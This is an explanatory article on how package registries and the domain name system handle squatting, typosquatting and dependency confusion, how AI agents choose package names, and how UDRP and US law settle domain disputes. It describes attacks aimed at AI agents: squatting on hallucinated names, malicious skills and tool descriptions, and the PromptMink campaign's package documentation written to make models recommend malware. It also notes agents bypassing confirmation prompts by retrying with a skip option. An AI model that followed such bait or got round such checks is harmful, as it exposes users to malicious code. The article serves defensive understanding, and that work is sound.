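# Governing Package Registries, Domain Names and Other Shared Namespaces When AI Agents Do the Looking Up

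## What is a shared namespace, and what is squatting?

A namespace is a set of names in which each name points to only one thing, such as the street names of a town or the usernames on a website. In a shared namespace, many unrelated parties register names, and many others rely on those names to find things. The best known is the domain name system (DNS), which holds the names in web addresses, such as wikipedia.org. Programmers also depend on package registries, such as PyPI (the Python Package Index) for Python, npm for JavaScript, and Maven Central for Java. A package is a bundle of reusable code, and a registry is the body or service that records who holds each name in a namespace and answers lookups.

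Looking up a name, also called resolution, means finding what it stands for, such as a package to install or a server to contact. Squatting means holding a name to sell it, block others or deceive whoever looks it up, rather than to use it for what it suggests. Squatting is possible because most registries give an unclaimed name to the first party that registers it and check little else.

### Two lookups, step by step

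Suppose a programmer needs requests, a popular Python library for fetching web pages, and types "pip install requests". Following the Python Packaging User Guide's *Simple repository API*, pip, Python's standard installer, first changes capitals to lower case and replaces any run of hyphens, underscores and dots with a single hyphen, so that Silly_Walk and silly-walk are the same name. It then adds the resulting name to PyPI's base address and fetches the page there, which lists the files that the holder of the name has published. If nobody has registered the name, the page doesn't exist and the installation stops with an error.

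If the page exists, pip picks the file for the latest version that meets the programmer's constraints, according to its documentation. It downloads that file, reads which other packages it needs, and repeats the process for each of them. pip's developers say this continues until no dependency remains unresolved. pip then copies all the packages into place. One typed name can therefore set off a long series of lookups for names the programmer has never seen.

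This procedure checks only whether the string matches an entry, not whether the holder of the name is the party the programmer had in mind. According to pip's *Secure installs*, pip also doesn't check for remote tampering by default, and installation involves running arbitrary code from the package. So whoever controls a name on PyPI can run code on the machine of anyone who installs the package.

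A web address works differently because domain names form a tree. Jon Postel, the engineer who then oversaw the internet's central lists of names and numbers, described the tree in a 1994 memo, *Domain Name System Structure and Delegation*. It has an unnamed root with top-level domains such as .com and .org below it, and the manager of each domain can hand over the management of parts of it to others.

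A lookup follows those handovers from right to left. When someone opens docs.python.org, the browser passes the name to a resolver, a server often run by the user's internet provider. The resolver queries one of the root servers, which returns the location of the servers for .org. Those return the location of the servers chosen by the holder of python.org, which return the numerical address of the machine called docs.python.org. The browser then connects to that address. Resolvers keep recent answers for a while, so most lookups skip some of these steps. The .org registry determines only who holds python.org, and that holder controls everything to the left of the name.

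In both cases a machine acts on whatever the name points to at that moment. A person who opens a web address sees a page and may notice something wrong, but a package installation shows only a few lines of progress text.

### Why the first comer gets the name

Under first-come allocation, an unclaimed name goes to the first party to register it. In *The Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1999), the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks, described domain name registration in .com, .net and .org as simple, fast and relatively inexpensive. Applicants did not have to justify their choice of name. Nobody verified their contact details, and they could start using the name before their payment had cleared. WIPO credited these practices with lowering the barriers to entry and helping the internet to grow. By its estimate, registrations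 rose from about 100,000 at the start of 1995 to about 7.2 million in April 1999. Examiners probably could not have judged that many applications one at a time, at least at a price most applicants would have paid.

The rule is also neutral. Postel required the manager of a domain to apply the same rules to every request, which is easy when the only question is whether the name is free. The rule does not need a judge either. If two registrants disputed a name, the registration authority's only task in Postel's scheme was to give each of them the other's contact details. Applicants were responsible for making sure they were not infringing a trademark.

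First-come allocation settles who holds a name, but little else. The holder may have no connection with the company or project that the name suggests, may never use the name, or may disappear. Two parties may also have used the same name in good faith elsewhere. Trademark law lets firms in different trades or countries share a word, but a namespace has room for only one of them. WIPO concluded that the trademark system and the DNS had operated "without sufficient attention to each other", and that open registration practices had led to abusive registrations.

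Package registries have the same problem. Under PyPI's *Name Retention* policy, a developer who runs a project elsewhere has no claim to its name on PyPI if another project has already taken it, even if the developer's project is well known and the one on PyPI is not. Such rules involve a disagreement about what a name is. Postel thought it inappropriate to talk about "rights" and "ownership" in domains, and preferred to talk about responsibilities and service to the community. Python's developers were still discussing the question more than twenty years later, when one participant in the thread *Outstanding questions for PEP 541* (which includes Barker, 2017) described the underlying issue as whether names on PyPI are a community good or a personal good.

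### Four ways to build a name

How much a registry has to decide for itself depends on how its names are built.

PyPI has a flat namespace, which means that all packages share one pool of names, with no owner's name in front. *Package Index Name Retention* (Langa, 2017), the proposal that became PyPI's naming policy, starts from this fact. Names are short and easy to remember, but only one package can be called `requests`. The first person to claim a name owns it. PyPI's maintainers and the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind them, decide disputes over ownership.

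Good names in a flat pool run out. When npm had 141,898 packages, it told users that untaken names had become hard to find and offered scopes as the remedy. A scope is an owner's part of a name, placed before the package name, as in @babel/core. npm's *About scopes* explains that every user or organisation receives a matching scope on signing up, so two owners can each have a package called core without conflict. Scopes are optional on npm, so the flat pool remains. On Packagist, the main registry for the PHP language, every name has two parts, as in monolog/monolog. The first part is the vendor name. Once somebody publishes a package under it, only people who already maintain one of that vendor's packages can add new ones. The registry's rules thus determine who holds a scope, and the holder controls the names within it. But scopes still go to the first comer, so a squatter who takes a vendor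 name gets every name beneath it.

Maven Central bases its names on domain names. Whoever controls example.com can publish under com.example and any name that begins with it. To prove control, the applicant adds a text entry containing a key to the domain's DNS settings, and an automated system looks for it. Sonatype, the company that runs Maven Central, describes this procedure in *Register a Namespace*. Developers without a domain can use an account at a code-hosting service such as GitHub, which gives them a name like io.github.myusername. The check happens only once, which matters if the domain later lapses. Sonatype's *Why do I need to verify project ownership?* confirms that applicants may delete the text entry after the check.

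Sonatype's *Why are namespaces tied to DNS (or repository hosts)?* argues that anyone with enough authority in an organisation to control its domain is very probably entitled to publish for it too. Without the check, a small team would have to spend its time on trademark complaints. Domain registries and code hosts therefore decide ownership instead.

The Go language uses web addresses, such as golang.org/x/net, to name modules, its units of published code. According to the Go reference manual, a module's path should describe both what the module does and where to find it. A developer gets a name by putting code at that address, without applying for it.

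The go command has to search for the module that contains a package, because the package's path does not show where the module's path ends. For golang.org/x/net/html, it sends requests for the full path and for each shorter version of it, down to golang.org. If several modules contain the package, it uses the one with the longest path. The Go Wiki's *Go Modules* notes that downloads have gone through a public mirror by default since version 1.13. *Life of a Go module* explains that if the mirror does not have the module, the go command requests it from the original repository. The holder of golang.org controls all names that begin with it. For the many modules on GitHub, GitHub controls who holds each account name.

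None of these designs gets rid of first-come allocation. With scopes, it applies to the owner's name instead of the package name. Maven Central and Go rely on names from the DNS and code hosts, which also go mostly to whoever asks first.

### Kinds of squatting

Hoarding names for resale is the oldest kind of squatting. In the early days of domain registration, speculators registered the names of well-known companies and offered to transfer them for what the 2019 article *WIPO Conference "As the UDRP turns 20"* calls "a substantial ransom".

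The companies had to pay for the name or go without it, while a visitor who typed it usually found nothing worse than an empty page. English courts gave the companies some remedy through trademark law and the related law of passing off, most prominently in British Telecommunications v One in a Million, a 1998 case that the same article cites.

A squatter can also block a name without planning to sell it. Later developers then have to settle for a worse name, and their users have to learn it. PyPI treats a package as name squatting if it is empty or has no functionality, whatever the motive. That test is easy to apply, but it also catches people who are just being careful. Replying to the draft policy in *RFC*, Warsaw (2017) thought some short-term squatting might be appropriate, such as reserving names on PyPI shortly before uploading new projects. Others register a placeholder, an empty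 entry that stops anyone else from registering the name. One example is PyPI's *pipsec*, whose makers write in its description that they "squatted the name for a future project against malicious squatting". An entry on Packagist (2023) exists only to claim the vendor name thamm-it, and nobody has ever installed it. In *PyPI as a Project repository vs. Name registry*, Python developers have since debated an exception for empty projects that serve a real purpose, such as keeping names consistent with other software distributions.

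Typosquatting means registering a misspelling of a known name, such as reqeusts for requests, and waiting for people to type it by mistake. Someone who mistypes a package name may run the squatter's code, and someone who mistypes a web address may enter their password into a copy of their bank's site. The owner of the real name is also harmed, because the squatter exploits its reputation. PyPI's name normalization rules out variants that differ only in capitals or punctuation, but not those with swapped letters.

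In an attack known as dependency confusion, a squatter registers the name of an organisation's private package on a public registry. The victim makes no typing error. Many organisations keep internal packages in their own repository and set up their installers to search both that repository and PyPI. According to its documentation, pip gives no location priority, but checks them all and takes the best match by version number. An outsider who learns an internal name can therefore register it on PyPI, publish a higher version, and have the installer choose it. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning project, had an internal package called torchtriton but had not claimed that name on PyPI, and an attacker published a malicious version under it.

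Stufft (2023), in *Extending the Repository API to Mitigate Dependency Confusion Attacks*, traced the problem to the lack of a single global namespace for Python packages. Each repository is a separate namespace, and installers silently merge them. Stufft proposed that repositories publish data showing which projects are the same across repositories, so that installers could stop with an error at an unexplained duplicate. Python's developers accepted the idea provisionally, provided that PyPI, at least one other repository and pip all implemented it. Three years later those conditions were still unmet, and the developers rejected the proposal.

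Finally, a squatter can take over a lapsed name. When a domain expires, the next registrant receives visitors and email meant for the previous holder, and can sometimes pass checks that rely on the domain, including those behind Maven names. The people harmed had good reason to trust the name, because they typed it correctly and it may have worked for years.

### What a registry can change

Registries differ in how they respond to all this, but they have much the same levers to work with:

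- Who may register. PyPI is open to anyone. By 1994 .edu was accepting new registrations only from four-year colleges and universities, and .gov only from US federal agencies.
- At what price. Domain holders pay a recurring fee, whereas public packages on PyPI and npm cost nothing to register.
- What is reserved. PyPI's maintainers declare some names unavailable for security reasons, and some registries grant prefix reservations, which give one holder the sole right to register new names beginning with a given string.
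- How disputes are decided. A registry can stay out of them, as Postel wanted, rule on them itself, or send them to outside arbitrators or the courts.
- When names lapse. A domain expires unless its holder renews it. A PyPI name has no expiry date, though the maintainers can transfer an abandoned one under strict conditions.
- What proof of identity the registry requires. This ranges from a working account to Maven Central's check of domain control. In 1999 WIPO recommended that accurate contact details be a condition of holding a domain.

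Most of these rules date from when a person typed a name or copied it from somewhere. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through software, such as installing packages or opening web addresses, and it may supply the name from memory. Sometimes it produces a hallucinated name, which is a name nobody has registered. The lookup then fails unless someone registers the name first.

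## How many lookups come from AI agents, and how do agents choose names?

Machines already make most package downloads and, by some counts, most requests for web pages. How many of those machines are AI agents is much less clear, because published figures often lump together three groups:

- Automated clients are any programs that fetch things without a person at the keyboard. Most of them work through a fixed list.
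- AI crawlers are automated clients that copy web pages, either to train models or to supply current facts for their answers.
- Choosing agents are AI agents that settle for themselves which name to look up.

Choosing agents are the new problem for naming rules. A build script can also fetch a malicious package, but somebody else picked the name.

### Who downloads packages?

The four largest package registries served 9.8 trillion downloads in 2025, according to Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026). npm served 7.97 trillion of them, Maven Central 839 billion, PyPI 805 billion, and NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, 223 billion. The total is more than a thousand downloads per person on Earth, so programmers clearly did not request them all by hand.

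Much of the total comes from build servers, which usually rebuild and test a project automatically when programmers change it. Many of these servers start each run with an empty disk and download every dependency again, even if they fetched it an hour earlier. Sonatype's *Trust At Machine Scale* attributes a lot of the traffic to these repeat downloads.

Sonatype also found that the three largest cloud providers accounted for 86.4% of Maven Central's downloads but held only 32.5% of the addresses that contacted it. Sonatype's press release (2026) gives this as a figure for 2025, but in the full report it comes from a "latest snapshot" of about 125 billion requests, far fewer than the year's 839 billion downloads. A cloud address shows only who owns the machine, and the customer renting it could be running a build server, an online shop or an AI agent.

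Another widely repeated figure is that less than 1% of IP addresses produce 82% of the demand on Maven Central. Pam (2026), in *Open source devs consider making hogs pay for every download*, quotes it from an article in The Register, which got it from Brian Fox, Sonatype's chief technology officer. Fox (2025), in *Beyond IPs*, gives almost the same figure, with 1% of addresses using 83% of bandwidth. Sonatype first published that figure in 2024, when coding agents were still rare, so they can't have caused the concentration. Large companies often send all their traffic through a few shared addresses, so one address may represent thousands of programmers and servers.

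These figures also don't show whether a person or an agent chose the packages. A build server installs whatever a project's dependency file lists. If an agent adds one line to that file, servers with no AI in them may fetch the package thousands of times, and the traffic looks the same as if a person had added the line.

### Bots, crawlers and agents on the web

In June 2026 Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, announced that bots now generated more online traffic than people. Cloudflare's tracker put the bots' share at 57.5%. Prince attributed the change to the rapid growth of agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments*.

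That figure covers requests for web pages, not all internet traffic, according to VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data*. AI bots of every kind averaged only 4.2% of those requests in 2025, and non-AI bots were already making more requests than humans at the start of that year. Agents may have pushed bots into the majority in 2026, but older kinds of bot probably still make most of the bot requests. Companies also disagree about when bots overtook humans. Thales, a French security firm, dates it to 2023, according to *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026). No company sees the whole web, and there is no standard way to count.

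The largest growth figure comes from HUMAN Security, a firm that screens website traffic for bots. Traffic from AI agents and from browsers with built-in agents grew by 7,851% in a year, or about eighty-fold, according to its report *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026). HUMAN acknowledges that this traffic started from a very low base. In December 2025 agents produced only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, compared with 74% from crawlers gathering training data and 24% from scrapers, which fetch current pages for AI products.

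In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*, a HUMAN Security spokesman said that agents made up about 2% of all the online traffic the firm observed. This is hard to reconcile with the report, where the 1.7% is a share of AI-driven traffic only, and the spokesman may have been quoting that figure loosely. Growth in agentic traffic has since slowed. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) records a rise of 14.8% in June 2026 and a fall of 3.8% in July.

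HUMAN's count isolates agents, but it doesn't show how they found the sites they visited. An agent whose user named a shop counts the same as one that recalled the shop's address by itself. Some of the scrapers may also belong with the agents that choose addresses, because a chatbot that fetches a page to answer a question may have picked the address itself. HUMAN also sees only visits to its customers' sites, so if an agent misremembers a bank's address and lands on a squatter's page, the data won't include that visit.

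Agents are also hard to identify reliably. HUMAN found that many requests labelled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity came from somebody else's machines. Osmonbekov reports that agentic browsers which imitate human behaviour routinely get past bot filters. The distinction between bots and humans is also becoming less clear. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives the example of a chief executive who has a browser summarise the news.

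### Does any registry count agents?

Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets, comes closest to counting lookups from AI agents. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex set environment variables, labelled values that other programs on the same machine can read. Since April 2026, Hugging Face's Python library has checked for these values and added the agent's name to each request. By early June, it had counted 48.6 million requests from about 39,500 users of Claude Code and 36.4 million from about 34,800 users of Codex, according to Hugging Face's *Designing the hf CLI as an agent-optimized way to work* (2026).

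Hugging Face publishes a dataset that gives each agent's share of agent traffic, but not agents' share of all traffic. It omits requests that bypass the library, and in May 2026 nearly 60% of the agent requests came from tools that Hugging Face could not identify. A request also counts as an agent's even when the user specified the exact model to download, so the data don't show how often agents choose models themselves.

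PyPI's public logs are less informative. *Python Ecosystem Tool and Build Backend Statistics* says they record the package, its version, the installer and whether a build server made the request, but mentions no field for agents. The installer has to fill in even the build-server field, and Poetry, a popular Python tool, doesn't. In the thread *pre-PEP*, Python developers have discussed a standard format for such information, partly so that PyPI can collect reliable statistics from installers other than pip. PyPI would still be relying on what clients report about themselves, and the documentation of *agenthint*, a small library for detecting agents, warns that its signals are easy to fake.

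DNS operators have even less information. A DNS query contains a name and the type of record wanted, but doesn't identify the program that made the request. Shared resolvers also sit between users and the domain registry, so the registry could hardly tell an agent's lookup from a person's in its ordinary logs.

### What the indirect evidence suggests

Researchers have no direct count, so they have looked for signs of agents in download statistics. Pedraza Jiménez and Osborne, in *Data deep dive #1*, studied 40 popular Python libraries for data science. Downloads grew by about 2.4% a month on average in the 16 months before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, and by over 5.4% a month in the 16 months after.

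They then compared these downloads with those of the software kits that programmers use to connect to five AI companies' models. After removing long-term trends, they found that the average weekly correlation rose from 0.18 in the period after ChatGPT's launch to 0.37 in the period after Claude Code's. Of the 200 pairings in the later period, 96 were statistically significant.

Pedraza Jiménez and Osborne stress that correlation isn't causation and that the kits are an imperfect proxy for agents. Downloads of data libraries and AI kits could move together for other reasons. Both could dip over Christmas, and a company building an AI product may install one of each in the same automated run. A single pipeline can also distort the numbers. Amplifying's *npm downloads* describes a week in May 2026 when daily installations of Codex jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million, then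 fell straight back.

*AI Has Taken Over Open Source* (Staltz, 2026) compares web searches with package downloads. Google searches for React date pickers, the calendar widgets used in web forms, have fallen by about 80% since 2024, while downloads of the package react-datepicker have kept growing. Staltz, who works for the security firm Socket, infers that developers have stopped browsing for packages and that AI now largely controls the software supply chain. The first inference is plausible. The second is less certain, because a programmer may ask a chatbot for suggestions and then choose, and build servers can raise downloads without anyone choosing a package.

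Code changes are closer to the moment when someone chooses a package. Amplifying's *JavaScript Coding Agents* found signs of AI agents in 237,000 pull requests, or proposed changes, to public JavaScript projects in May 2026, which was 17.4% of the total. This is probably an undercount, because agents that run in a terminal often work under the developer's own identity. Most code changes don't add a package, so 17.4% is not the agents' share of package choices.

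The evidence doesn't show that agents are the main consumers of packages or domain names. They could still make a large share of new choices of package or domain name, and those choices matter most to a squatter. Once an agent adds a package to a project, build servers can install that package for years.

### How an agent arrives at a name

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add a date picker to a website. The agent may write a package name without checking a registry. Its language model has learned from training text which names tend to appear in which contexts, and it produces a likely one. This works well for famous packages but less well for obscure or recent ones.

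Sonatype analyzed 37,000 upgrade recommendations and found that GPT-5, a model from 2025, invented 27.8% of the component versions it recommended when it worked from memory, without current registry data. This figure covers only version numbers, but models also invent package names. An agent that can query the registry has less need to guess.

A person who mistypes "requests" as "reqeusts" may notice the error, but a hallucinated name can be perfectly spelled, and the programmer may never read it. Sonatype quotes Katie Norton of the market research firm IDC as saying that developers accept an average of 39% of AI-generated code without revision. Software is better than people at checking spelling, though. It can compare a name letter by letter with every popular package and look up when it was registered, but it can't tell from the name alone whether the package is the one the programmer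 needs.

The agent may instead search the web or a registry. A person comparing the results might recognise an author or remember a colleague's warning. An agent may lack that experience, but it can read more of the record. Hugging Face's command-line tool shows people a table cut to fit the screen but gives agents every field in full, including exact creation dates. An agent could compare the age, owner and release history of fifty packages in less time than a person takes to read about one. Staltz thinks agents already generally choose better packages than people would, but gives no comparison to support this.

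Often the agent can copy the installation command, including the package's name, from the project's documentation. This avoids misremembering the name, but the agent also copies any mistake on the page, including a name that nobody has claimed. An agent working quickly may run the command where a careful reader might hesitate because the page is ten years old or the site doesn't seem to belong to the project. A program could check whether the package's registry entry and the documentation link to the same source code, and whether that code links back to them.

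An agent can also take names from a skill, an instruction file that it loads before starting work. Hugging Face generates a skill from its tool's actual commands and updates it with every release. In the company's tests, the skill cut the average number of commands per task from about ten to about seven, largely because the agents stopped guessing. A malicious skill could supply a wrong name, and the agent might use it in every later task. The person who installed the skill may have read it once or not at all. Software can record a digital fingerprint of the file and stop if the file changes, which is much more reliable than rereading it.

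Skills can also improve how agents choose packages. In January 2026 Nesbitt, who writes about package management, published one that makes Claude Code evaluate packages before suggesting them.

Tool descriptions play a similar role when an agent connects to outside services. The agent receives a list of tools, each with a short description, and picks one that seems to fit the task. The user may never see the list, so they may not notice that an unknown developer wrote the tool. Software could check whether the company named in the description controls the server behind the tool. A tool's output can also suggest the next lookup. Many of Hugging Face's commands end by printing the exact command to run next, which saves an agent work but also makes it easy to follow a bad suggestion.

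Agents can bypass confirmation prompts that might make a person pause. Hugging Face's tool normally asks for confirmation before it deletes something. An agent can't answer the prompt, so in agent mode the command fails with an error that names the option for skipping confirmation. The agent can then retry immediately with that option. A fixed rule, such as refusing packages registered in the past few days, would be harder to bypass, provided the agent can't switch it off.

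### Descriptions written to attract agents

Agents choose partly by reading, so publishers have a reason to write for them. Much of this writing is harmless. Hugging Face, for instance, ends its help pages with examples because agents can match a task to an example faster than they can interpret a description.

Criminals can use the same approach. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes PromptMink, a campaign that the security firm ReversingLabs traced through 60 packages, mostly on npm, over seven months. ReversingLabs attributes it to a group linked to North Korea. The attackers published bait packages that offered working functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code. Each bait package depended on many well-known packages and a few malicious ones, which stole passwords and other secrets. When npm removed one of the malicious packages in October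 2025, the attackers published a replacement with the same code that day and pointed the bait to it, while the bait kept its reputation.

The bait packages' documentation praised how well they worked. Pezo believes the attackers wrote it to make AI models recommend the packages, and points to two cases. In January 2026, a bot on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, wrote that one of the bait packages had a function it needed. In February, somebody added the same package to a cryptocurrency trading project, in a change that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author.

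Two cases are weak evidence that the campaign deceived agents more effectively than people, and a co-author label doesn't prove that the model picked the package. The motive is also an inference, since glowing documentation attracts human programmers too. But the method is plausible, and it has an advantage over deceiving people because, as Pezo points out, attackers can test a description before using it. They can give a model typical programming tasks, see whether it recommends their package, and rewrite the description until it does.

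Checking how a name is spelled or whether it exists would not have stopped PromptMink's bait packages, because they were real and did what the agents needed. One was in a scope that included the name of Solana, a well-known blockchain, which may have made it look official. On npm, a scope like that shows only that somebody registered it first.

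## How have domain name disputes been settled?

People were registering other companies' names as domains years before npm existed, so the domain name system has the longest record of rules against squatting. The main ones date from 1998 and 1999: an American court ruling, an American statute, and an international procedure, the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP). Earlier, one registry had tried to settle disputes itself, and that went badly.

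### A registry takes sides

In 1993 a small company called Network Solutions took over the registration of .com names under a US government contract. It assigned two and a half employees to the work and gave each name to the first applicant, as Litman (2000) recalls in *The DNS Wars*. A fan of Wile E. Coyote cartoons got acme.com without owning any of the more than 100 trademark registrations for Acme that Litman had counted.

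Some trademark owners sued Network Solutions as well as the holder of the name. In July 1995 the company adopted a policy apparently meant to keep it out of court. According to *Analysis and Suggestions Regarding NSI Domain Name Trademark Dispute Policy* (Oppedahl, 1996), the owner of a registered trademark identical to a domain name only had to write a letter. Network Solutions would then cut off the name after 30 days, unless the holder produced its own trademark registration. The trademark owner did not have to show infringement. By May 1996 Network Solutions had cut off about 200 names.

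One of the 30-day letters went to Roadrunner Computer Systems, an internet provider in New Mexico. About 700 customers had roadrunner.com in their email addresses, but Warner Brothers owned a trademark in the cartoon Road Runner and wanted the name. The provider stopped the cut-off by suing Network Solutions. Other domain holders rushed to register trademarks in Tunisia, the only country they had found that could issue one within 30 days. Network Solutions closed that loophole in September 1996.

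Oppedahl argued that trademark owners were using Network Solutions' policy to win cases they could never have won in court. He also suspected that the company had worked out which side was more likely to sue and favoured it. That is speculation about motive, but no domain name holder went to court to fight back in the first eight months, so favouring trademark owners did keep the company out of legal trouble. Any registry that decides disputes while worrying about its own legal bills has the same incentive to favour the side more likely to sue.

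### Panavision v. Toeppen

In December 1995 Panavision, which makes film cameras, tried to register panavision.com and found that Dennis Toeppen already had it. His site showed aerial photographs of Pana, Illinois. He offered to give up the name for $13,000, and when Panavision refused, he registered panaflex.com, which matched its other trademark. That site displayed only the word "Hello". Toeppen held domains matching more than 100 other trademarks, including those of Lufthansa and Delta Airlines.

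Existing law did not fit the case well. Trademark infringement requires a likelihood that consumers will be confused, and they were unlikely to mistake Toeppen's photographs of a small town for a camera company's site. Panavision therefore relied on dilution, the weakening of a famous trademark's ability to identify its owner's goods. That claim required "commercial use" of the trademark, and Toeppen argued that he was selling nothing under it and that a domain name is simply an address.

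A federal appeals court ruled against him in 1998 (opinion reproduced in Seltzer, *Internet Law 2006*, 2006). The judges held that trying to sell the trademark back to its owner was a commercial use. They also rejected the argument that a domain name is only an address, because customers who don't know a company's domain often guess that it matches the company's name. A search engine might return hundreds of sites, and some customers would give up. Litman thought the court had to do "a fair amount of maneuvering" to reach this result, since merely registering a name isn't normally a commercial use.

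The argument about guessing grew weaker as search engines improved, because people no longer needed to guess addresses. AI agents that supply an address from memory make it relevant again.

### The 1999 US act

In response to the ruling, many squatters stopped making offers that a court could treat as commercial use, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's report *The Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act* (1999). Trademark owners often paid them anyway, because lawsuits cost more. The holder of umbro.com had asked the sportswear company Umbro for $50,000, another $50,000 for an internet charity, and a free lifetime supply of soccer equipment.

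Congress passed the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act later that year. According to the Ninth Circuit's *15.33 Anti-Cybersquatting (15 U.S.C. § 1125(d))*, a trademark owner must prove that the defendant registered, trafficked in or used a domain name, that the name is identical or confusingly similar to the owner's trademark, and that the defendant had a bad-faith intent to profit from that trademark. The owner no longer has to show that the defendant sold anything under the name.

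The act also lets a trademark owner claim statutory damages of $1,000 to $100,000 per domain name without proving any financial loss. If the holder has given false contact details and can't be found, the owner can sue the name itself and have a court transfer or cancel it. The owner can't get damages in such a suit, so the act mainly deters squatters whom a court can identify.

The courts soon applied the act to peta.org, which Michael Doughney had registered in 1995 for a site called "People Eating Tasty Animals". The animal rights group PETA sued. Doughney said the site was a parody, but he had told a reporter that if PETA wanted one of his domains, "they should make me an offer". An appeals court ruled against him in 2001, finding that the domain name alone suggested PETA and that visitors could discover the parody only after reaching the site. A disclaimer on the site would also fail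 to warn software that connects to an address without reading the page.

### How a UDRP case works

Suing a squatter is slow and expensive, and the squatter may live in another country. In 1999 WIPO recommended a uniform procedure that would work across borders. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system, adopted it that year as the UDRP. Every accredited registrar (a company that sells domain registrations to the public) must include the policy in its contract with customers, so anyone who registers a .com name agrees to it in advance.

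Suppose an insurer called Quillmere owns a trademark in its name and runs a staff benefits site at benefits.quillmere.com. A stranger registers quillmerebenefits.com and puts up a copy of the log-in page to collect passwords. An employee or an AI agent might easily guess that address.

Quillmere can complain because it owns a trademark. WIPO accepts complaints from trademark owners anywhere in the world, including owners of unregistered trademarks who can support their claim. Quillmere chooses one of the dispute providers that ICANN has approved, such as WIPO, and files a complaint. ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (1999) requires it to prove three things:

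1. The domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark.
2. The holder has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
3. The holder registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

The first is easy to show here, because the domain contains the whole trademark and adding "benefits" doesn't distinguish it. The holder could contest the second by showing that it had genuinely traded under the name before it heard of the dispute, that people commonly knew it by that name, or that it was making fair or non-commercial use of it. A real consultancy called Quillmere Benefits might well keep the domain on one of these grounds, but the stranger with the copied log-in page has none of them.

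For the third, the policy lists four kinds of evidence, though a panel may consider others:

- The holder acquired the name mainly to sell or rent it to the trademark owner or a competitor for more than it cost.
- The holder registered it to keep the owner from using the matching name, and has done this repeatedly.
- The holder registered it mainly to disrupt a competitor's business.
- The holder is using it to attract visitors for commercial gain by creating confusion with the trademark.

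The last of these fits the copied log-in page.

Quillmere pays WIPO $1,500, of which $1,000 goes to the panellist who decides the case. The fee covers up to five domain names with the same holder. A panel of three costs $4,000, according to GigaLaw's *What it Costs to File a UDRP Complaint*. If Quillmere chooses one panellist and the holder wants three, they split the $4,000 equally. Otherwise the holder pays nothing.

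WIPO obtains the holder's details from the registrar and notifies the holder, who then has 20 days to respond and can get four more on request. If the holder doesn't respond, WIPO still appoints a panel, which decides on the evidence it has. Each side normally submits written arguments only once. A case should take about two months from filing.

A panel can only cancel the name or transfer it to the complainant, and cannot award damages. The registrar waits ten business days before carrying out the decision. If the holder sues within that time, the registrar leaves the name unchanged until the lawsuit ends. Either side can also go to court before or after the panel hears the case. Seltzer notes that American courts do not have to defer to the panel's decision.

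So the copied log-in page could stay online for about ten weeks. Quillmere may persuade the registrar or hosting company to act sooner, but the UDRP has no procedure for taking a site down while a case is pending. In 2025 WIPO handled a case in which a squatter had nearly diverted $800,000 to a fraudulent bank account. Transferring a domain can't recover money already lost, though it can stop the next attempt.

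### The same fraud without a trademark

Now suppose the stranger registers staffbenefitslogin.com instead. The site imitates a typical benefits portal without naming any company, and some employees, or agents acting for them, enter their passwords. The harm is the same, but the domain contains nobody's trademark. Only trademark owners can complain under the UDRP, so neither the employees nor their employer can use it. That matters for phantom squatting, in which someone registers domains that AI models tend to invent, because the squatter can pick invented names that contain no brand.

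Having a brand does not always establish trademark rights. Raheja's *Business Divorce Dressed Up as Cybersquatting Ends in RDNH Finding* describes a 2026 case in which two companies behind a retirement community complained about chainbridgeestates.com. They had no registered trademark, and the panel found their evidence of an unregistered one insufficient. That evidence included an Instagram page with 708 followers and a Facebook page with 51. A small open-source project with no registered trademark might face the same difficulty, even if thousands of programs depended on it.

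The date a domain was registered can also decide a case. The maker of an AI image app called Creart lost a case over creart.ai because the holder had registered the domain a month before the app's first trademark. The complainant offered no evidence that the holder knew of the app, and the holder plausibly said it had come up with the name independently by combining "create" and "art". A panel can make an exception when someone deliberately targets a brand that is about to get its trademark, but it needs proof.

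The UDRP's third test requires bad faith in both registration and use, so a name registered honestly is usually safe even if its owner later misuses it. Some panellists tried to get around this with a theory of "retroactive bad faith". WIPO's guide to UDRP case law gave the theory some support until 2017, when WIPO removed the passage. The Internet Commerce Association (ICA), which represents the domain industry, welcomed the change (CircleID, *ICA Applauds WIPO for Removing Misguided Retroactive Bad Faith*, 2017). The American act is broader because bad-faith use alone can be enough. The Ninth Circuit notes that holding on to a name as leverage in a business dispute can count as bad-faith use.

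### Early protection and faster remedies

From 2013, ICANN allowed hundreds of new domain endings, such as .shop, alongside .com and .org. Trademark owners worried that they would have to buy or fight over their names in every one, so ICANN added extra protections.

The Trademark Clearinghouse is a central database where owners record proof of their trademarks once, instead of sending it to every registry. Each new domain ending opens with a sunrise period of at least 30 days, when only owners with a recorded trademark can register the matching name. For at least 90 days after the ending opens to the public, anyone who tries to register a matching name sees a warning. If they register the name anyway, the trademark owner receives a notice.

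The Clearinghouse is the only part of the system that acts before a squatter gets the name, but it generally covers only exact matches. Quillmere could claim quillmere.shop during the sunrise period, but the Clearinghouse would not normally protect quillmerebenefits.shop. It also protects only owners who take part, and they may have to pay for a registration in each new ending.

The Uniform Rapid Suspension system (URS) is a cheaper procedure for obvious cases, used mainly for names with the newer endings. The trademark owner pays a few hundred dollars and must meet a higher standard of proof than under the UDRP, and the holder has 14 days to respond. If the owner wins, the registry suspends the name for the rest of its registration period, and visitors see a notice instead of the site. The owner does not get the name, and somebody else may register it after it expires. An owner who wants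 the name must then file a UDRP case.

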